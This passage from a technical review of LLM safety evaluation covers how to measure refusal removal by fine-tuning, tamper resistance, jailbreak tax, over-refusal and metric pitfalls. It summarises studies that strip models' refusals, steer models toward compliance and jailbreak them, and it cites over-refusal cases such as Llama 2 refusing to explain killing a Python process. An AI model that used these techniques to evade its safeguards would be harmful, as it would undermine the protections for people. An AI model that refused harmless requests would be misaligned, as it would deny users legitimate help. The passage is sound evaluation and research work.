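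$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}.$$

Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 models hardly changed their knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Compliance typically started below 5%, although it was higher for Llama 3.3 70B, and rose as high as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and the largest model, multiplying accuracy by that rise would give a gap of about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The gap therefore grows with model size even if every model loses its refusals equally.

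The measure is useful because the two stripped models would look equally dangerous on harmful-output rate alone. But the product has no clear zero point, since a model that knows nothing, guesses every WMDP answer and complies 95% of the time would score 0.24. The two factors also come from different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product could overestimate the danger if a model does well on WMDP but can't answer the dangerous questions correctly.

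### Resistance over the course of an attack

A before-and-after comparison doesn't show how long a safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure the model repeatedly during fine-tuning. At step $t$ they multiply safety $S(t)$, which is one minus WMDP biology accuracy, by capability $C(t)$, which is average accuracy on three ordinary tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve. Their published values imply that they divide it by the total number of steps, $T$:

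$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose two models both have a capability score of 0.6 and a safety score that drops from 0.7 to 0.4 during 500 steps of fine-tuning. If the drop comes at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second, the integrals of capability times safety, averaged over the 500 steps, are 0.38 and 0.26. A test at the end would give both models 0.24.

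The published scores for eleven models run from 0.358 for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini down to 0.145 for Llama 3 8B with TAR, though the text of the paper gives the TAR score as 0.161. These scores are hard to interpret, because a model that guessed every answer would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a score of 0.19, which is better than TAR's. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the four-option questions correctly. Guessing would get about 25% right, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format, which raises its score on the safety test and lowers its scores on the capability tests.

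Small differences in the ranking also mean little. A Llama 3 8B model with a safeguard called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, which the paper describes as better than the unprotected baseline's 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, and the baseline was the newer Llama 3.1, so the 0.005 difference is no evidence that the safeguard worked. Measuring along the way is still a good idea. For a refusal safeguard, an evaluator could use one minus the harmful-output rate as $S(t)$ and publish both curves and their combined area.

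### OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a capable adversary could do with it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts was near 0%, and it kept its general capabilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

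On one set of free-response biology questions, the model intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training removed its refusals, the model outperformed human experts on the same questions, but it remained below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add beyond that of models already available. On external biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. They hadn't fine-tuned the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison understates what those models could do and probably overstates the danger gpt-oss adds. For a release decision, that is the safer error. The added risk also depends on which other models are available, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since the mid-2025 comparison.

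### Can tampering predict other failures?

Tampering might also help evaluators anticipate attacks that don't change the weights. Evaluators can't test a model against jailbreaks that don't exist yet, so Che and colleagues propose testing it with tampering instead, much as engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than expected.

Researchers made 64 versions of Llama 3 8B with biology knowledge removed, saving eight stages from each of eight unlearning methods, and added one published TAR model. They tried five input attacks and six kinds of tampering on every version. For the best version from each method, WMDP accuracy was between 24% and 32% before any attack, and no input attack raised it above 39%. Tampering raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. TAR reached only 36%, but its answers were barely fluent even before any attack.

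The stronger of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Most of the researchers couldn't see the private attack, so it was a better test of how fine-tuning compares with unfamiliar attacks. In this setting, fine-tuning nearly always gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input attack could achieve.

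Predicting which models are more vulnerable is harder. Che and colleagues used results from some attacks to predict the success of the most damaging input attack on each model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, which raised the variation explained from 59% to 69%. Part of this modest improvement may come from having more attacks to choose from, since a wider choice makes it more likely that some combination will fit well by chance.

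The 65 models are also far from independent, because they all derive from Llama 3 8B and most are successive stages of the same training runs. Che and colleagues rightly do not treat their p-values as formal tests. Tampering results poorly predicted performance on a different biology test, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of harm.

The evidence on refusals is more limited. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and used StrongREJECT to measure compliance. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than input attacks, but there was no clear correlation between their effects. With nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a useful relationship.

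Another problem with using strong tampering as a predictor is that it can leave different models with similar scores. In Hossain and colleagues' results, every ordinary model with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Scores that close can serve as an upper bound, but they can't distinguish a model that resists jailbreaks well from one that doesn't. Milder changes may be more informative. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the kinds of tampering that still correlated with the success of the private attack were pruning, which removes the least important weights, and harmless fine-tuning.

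## What a fall in the refusal rate does and does not show

A stressed model can refuse fewer harmful requests without producing more harmful outputs, because it may instead give harmless answers or incoherent text. For example, it might respond to a request for a scam script with advice on spotting scams. The table sorts the outputs in the running example into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent text, assuming that the labels are correct.

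| Outcome | Baseline | Stress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 360 (90%) | 260 (65%) | −25 points |
| Harmful answer | 32 (8%) | 52 (13%) | +5 points |
| Harmless answer | 8 (2%) | 28 (7%) | +5 points |
| Incoherent text | 0 (0%) | 60 (15%) | +15 points |

Refusals fell by 25 percentage points, but harmful answers rose by only 5. An evaluator who counted every output other than a refusal as harmful would report that the harmful-output rate rose from 10% to 35%. The largest increase was in incoherent text, which is a serious fault but not a harmful answer.

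Many studies use fewer than four labels. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and had judges label each output as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Incoherent text has no obvious place in this scheme, which matters little for unstressed models but can matter a great deal under stress. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) steered Qwen 2.5 32B toward wrong answers to factual questions, and 55% of its responses at the highest steering strength were incoherent.

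A refusal can also be hard to distinguish from a harmless answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's refusals but steers them toward explanations and constructive alternatives. One judge might count such a response as a refusal and another as a harmless answer, so they would report different refusal rates but the same harmful-output rate.

### What to divide by

The harmful-output rate under stress depends on which outputs the evaluator includes in the total.

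| Harmful answers as a share of | Baseline | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 32/400 = 8% | 52/400 = 13% |
| Coherent outputs | 32/400 = 8% | 52/340 = 15.3% |
| All outputs except refusals | 32/40 = 80% | 52/140 = 37.1% |
| Coherent outputs except refusals | 32/40 = 80% | 52/80 = 65% |

The first two rows show a rise and the last two show a fall, although the outputs are the same. An evaluator who chose the denominator after seeing the results could make the stress look harmful or protective. Choosing the denominator in advance prevents this. Dividing by all requests is the best default because it measures how often a request leads to harm and keeps every request in the paired comparison.

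Dropping the 60 incoherent outputs would leave 60 requests with a baseline result but no stressed result. If long or technical requests are more likely to produce gibberish, they will also make up a smaller share of the remaining 340 requests than of the original 400.

A best-of-K rate is less sensitive to whether meaningless answers are filtered out or labeled harmless, since its denominator is the number of requests. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues filtered out answers made up entirely of placeholder symbols. As long as each request keeps at least one answer, this gives the same rate as labeling those answers harmless. In a one-shot test, the same filter would shrink the denominator and raise the rate.

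### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often ones that look harmful. When someone asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), it declined to explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

Measuring over-refusal helps to distinguish two kinds of damage. One can picture a model as computing a danger score for each request and refusing when the score passes a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

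$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $F$ is the refusal rate on harmless ones, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose the model in the running example refuses 10% of harmless requests at baseline.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Stress that raises the threshold | 65% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
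| Stress that lowers only warranted refusals | 65% | 10% | 1.7 |

A test with only harmful requests would give the same refusal rate for both stresses. The first stress makes the model more willing to answer everything, which a stricter system prompt might reverse. The second makes the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is probably harder to repair. Incoherent text can also lower both refusal rates, so the evaluator should count all four outcomes on the harmless requests too.

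XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is the most common test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and 200 similarly constructed unsafe ones. Beyer and colleagues consider its prompts clear but too few and too repetitive. OR-Bench is far larger, but language models wrote its prompts and some are ambiguous. One asks how to write an email that resembles phishing in order to learn the warning signs, and some developers might want a model to refuse that.

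Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or using the contrast set of CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset with 1,306 examples similar to XSTest's. They point out that large samples are practical for this test because each request needs only one answer and no attack. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds two newer sets. XSB has single prompts with labels on the words likely to trigger a refusal, and MS-XSB places harmless requests in longer conversations, where false refusals were especially common.

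Results on one prompt set may not carry over to another. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, Airavata, a model developed for Hindi, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but only 1.6% on XSTest.

The researchers in that study also seem to have divided their XSTest counts by all 450 prompts, instead of using the 250 safe prompts for refusals and the 200 unsafe prompts for harmful answers. Every rate is a multiple of 1/450, although the margins of error match samples of 250 and 200. If so, Llama 3 8B refused 19 of 250 safe prompts, or 7.6% instead of the reported 4.2%, and a DeepSeek R1 model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 56 of 200 unsafe prompts, or 28% instead of 12.4%. The correction would also raise Airavata's over-refusal rate on XSTest to 2.8%, still far below its rate on OR-Bench.

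### Two error rates, one trade-off

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that over-refusal and harmful compliance are nevertheless almost independent. Across their 21 models, the correlation between the two on OR-Bench was −0.032. They conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its vulnerability to harmful requests.

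This result depends heavily on Airavata, which refused 40.7% of harmless requests and also gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the study's published rates give a correlation of about −0.40 (p = 0.08), which looks much more like a trade-off. With so few models, neither correlation is precise.

Some models still have lower rates of both over-refusal and harmful output than others. Qwen 2.5 7B had an over-refusal rate of 0.8% and a harmful-output rate of 0.16%, while Llama 3 8B had rates of 11.1% and 0.3%. Changing one model's refusal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a model that better distinguishes safe requests from harmful ones can reduce both. *Beyond Over-Refusal* reports this kind of improvement in four Llama models, which answered more safe requests without a substantial loss of safety when prompts were rephrased or the models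 were told to ignore certain words.

Some researchers combine the two rates in one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones, and treats refusal as a detector of harmful requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are warranted. The F1 score is

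$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model that refused 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the ordinary ones would have an F1 score of 0.87. With 5,000 ordinary requests instead of 500, the same model would score 0.51, because the number of unwarranted refusals would grow tenfold. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same ratio of harmful to ordinary requests, and the refusal rates for each kind of request are more informative.

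### Differences, ratios and odds

Suppose a stress raises one model's harmful-output rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 40% to 50%. Which model the stress affected more depends on whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

| | 1% to 5% | 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 1.5 |

The difference is the best guide to practical consequences. For every 1,000 harmful requests, the first model gives 40 more harmful answers under stress, and the second gives 100 more.

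Ranking the models by ratio can give a different order if the evaluator counts harmless outputs instead of harmful ones. The harmless share falls from 99% to 95% in the first model and from 60% to 50% in the second. The first model keeps 96% of its original share and the second keeps only 83%, so the second now seems more affected. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching between harmful and harmless outputs only inverts it. It also fits the logistic models described earlier, but few readers have an intuitive sense of odds. Publishing both rates with their counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

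All three measures become less useful near 0% and 100%. A rate of 1% can't fall by more than 1 point, so even a perfect defense would look weak on a model that starts there. A powerful attack would look weak on a model that starts near 100%, because the rate can't rise much further.

Ratios are especially unreliable near 0%. If the count rises from 0 of 400 to 2 of 400, the ratio is undefined. Adding half an observation to each count, a common remedy, gives an odds ratio of about 5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 105 if the two runs are treated as independent. Judge errors also matter more near 0%. If a judge caught every harmful answer but also flagged 2% of the others, a true rise from 1% to 5% would appear as a rise from about 3% to 7%, and the measured ratio would be 2.3 instead of 5.

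### Models that start from different rates

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, then tested whether models that could detect this steering could also resist it. In the safety test, they steered the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B with a vector that encourages compliance. The table shows the share of 100 AdvBench requests that each version complied with.

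| Steering strength | Original | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% | 22 points |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 32 points |
| 8 | 4% | 37% | 33 points |
| 16 | 13% | 49% | 36 points |
| 32 | 19% | 55% | 36 points |

The paper describes the fine-tuned models as more susceptible to steering, but for this model, most of the gap in compliance existed before any steering was applied. The fine-tuned version complied more often without steering than the original did at the highest steering strength. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuning itself had weakened refusals.

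Which version steering affected more depends on the scale. At the highest strength, compliance rose by 32 percentage points in the fine-tuned version and 18 in the original, but the odds ratio was higher for the original, at about 23 compared with 4. The original gave only one compliant answer at baseline, so its odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 177. It is therefore unclear from these data which version was more susceptible to steering.

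The labels are another source of doubt, because a pattern-matching program sorted every output into compliance or refusal, including any incoherent text. A control version of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary data, would have shown how much of the 22-point gap came from fine-tuning in general.

A model can also start with a low harmful-output rate for reasons that have little to do with safety. Hossain and colleagues measured a StrongREJECT score of 0.31 for the pre-trained version of Mistral 7B and 0.64 for the version trained to follow instructions. After reading some outputs, they attributed the lower score mainly to the pre-trained model's difficulty following instructions.

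### Changes in the mix of requests

The overall rate of harmful answers can stay the same while the rate in every category rises, if the mix of requests changes. Suppose that half of the 400 requests are about fraud and half about violence, and the model gives 28 harmful answers on fraud (14%) and 4 on violence (2%). For the stress test, the evaluator uses a different selection, with 100 fraud requests and 300 violence requests. The model now gives 20 harmful answers on fraud (20%) and 12 on violence (4%). The total is 32 harmful answers, or 8%, in both tests.

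The remedy is to give each category the same weight in both conditions. With $w_c$ for the weight of category $c$ and $p_c$ for its rate, the adjusted rate is

$$p_{\text{adj}} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c.$$

With equal weights, the stressed rate in this example is 12%. Al Hasan and Biswas made a similar adjustment when they compared how often models refused prompts about different social groups, because some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts. The adjustment changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 percentage points for Teuken, a European model.

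A paired design normally keeps the mix of requests constant, but researchers sometimes have to drop requests partway through a study. When Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning. They then left out the benchmark's ten requests about promoting political beliefs, so some of their results cover 440 requests and others 430. Losing ten requests can change the rate by at most 2.3 percentage points. With a smaller set or more missing requests, the change could be larger than the effect of the stress.

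### Limits on answer length

Most evaluators stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. A refusal usually comes in the first sentence, so this limit has little effect on the refusal rate. But it can greatly lower the harmful-output rate if the model writes a long introduction and is cut off before it reaches anything harmful. A stress that makes answers wordier could then seem to make the model safer.

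HarmBench reports that measured attack success fell as longer outputs were allowed, and it recommends using a standard length. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that longer answers are less harmful, since text added at the end rarely undoes the harm of what came before. They suspect that the judge makes different errors on long answers. If so, a standard limit would make the results more consistent without making them accurate. Reporting how many answers hit the limit in each condition would at least show whether the stress had changed the length of the answers.

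### Answers that comply but don't help

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, on answers to SORRY-Bench's hate-speech requests. As they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the model complied more often, but the average toxicity of its compliant answers changed relatively little. When asked for insults to use against a relative, one version of the model responded with a remark about the economy. SORRY-Bench's judge classified the remark as compliance, but Perspective API scored it 0.04. A fine-tuned Mistral model answered the same request with abuse that scored 0.90.

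Toxicity scores have faults too, and would be a poor replacement for a judge because they can rate a refusal almost as toxic as a harmful response. In one example, a response that refused and scolded the user for being xenophobic scored 0.55, while a response that attacked Asian students scored 0.65.

Grading dangerous instructions is harder still, because the evaluator needs to know whether they would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse math or biology questions, then applied eight attacks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

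$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school math problems. Under an attack in which another model rewrites the request, it lost as much as 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Further fine-tuning to undo the refusals largely preserved accuracy, and so did filling the prompt with example dialogues. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were.

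The accuracy after an attack covers only the questions that the model answered. This is the right way to measure the quality of the answers, but it doesn't show how many correct answers an attacker gets overall. An attack that gets answers to 99% of questions, with 8% accuracy, yields correct answers to about 8% of all the questions. An attack that gets answers to only 20%, with 94% accuracy, yields correct answers to about 19%.

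Math problems are an imperfect substitute for dangerous tasks, and a model told to refuse math isn't in the same state as one trained to refuse to help with crime. To address this, Nikolić and colleagues reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them. Two attacks got answers to over 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with problems about harmless oddities such as unicorns, so the strange wording alone doesn't explain the loss.

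Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports average losses of 30% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the benchmark, but 0% to 25% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability in Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The newer study covers closed models, but open-weight models seem likely to follow a similar trend as they improve.

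The jailbreak tax is also easier to avoid with open-weight models, because an attacker can remove refusals by changing the weights. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the models' effective dangerous capabilities grew substantially. Their toolkit measures refusals, answer quality and dangerous capability separately. Hossain and colleagues set a limit on lost utility for a similar purpose.

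A high refusal rate can hide dangerous abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed selected weights from models to study how they produce harmful text. Some of the altered models refused almost everything related to harm, even requests to explain why something was harmful. To find out what the models could still do, the researchers supplied the opening words of each answer. Otherwise, they couldn't have distinguished a model that had lost an ability from one that refused to use it.

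### When a refusal rate is enough

Refusal rates are easy to measure, and judges tend to agree on them. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.36 for their harmful-output rates. Part of this gap may arise because over-refusal rates went as high as 50%, while most harmful-output rates were close to zero, where small disagreements weaken a correlation more. Still, for Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, the judges' harmful-output rates differed tenfold (0.11% and 1.12%), while their over-refusal rates were nearly the same (8.6% and 8.7%).

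The refusal rate is an imperfect measure of safety. Fraser and colleagues note that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark but be useless. Some developers have stopped treating refusal as the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by rewarding helpful answers and penalizing unsafe ones according to their severity. GPT-5 gave safer answers than the earlier model o3 to requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and it more often offered safe alternatives or partial help instead of flatly refusing. An evaluator who tracked only refusals could have mistaken this improvement for a decline in safety.

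A refusal rate does set an upper limit on harm, provided that answers which refuse and then comply don't count as refusals:

$$\text{harmful-output rate} \le 1 - \text{refusal rate}.$$

In the running example, the limit is 10% at baseline and 35% under stress. The 35% limit is too loose to be much use, since the actual rate is 13%. The limit is much more useful when a model refuses nearly every request. If a compressed model refuses 398 of 400 requests, at most 0.5% of its outputs can be harmful, and the evaluator can read the other two responses.
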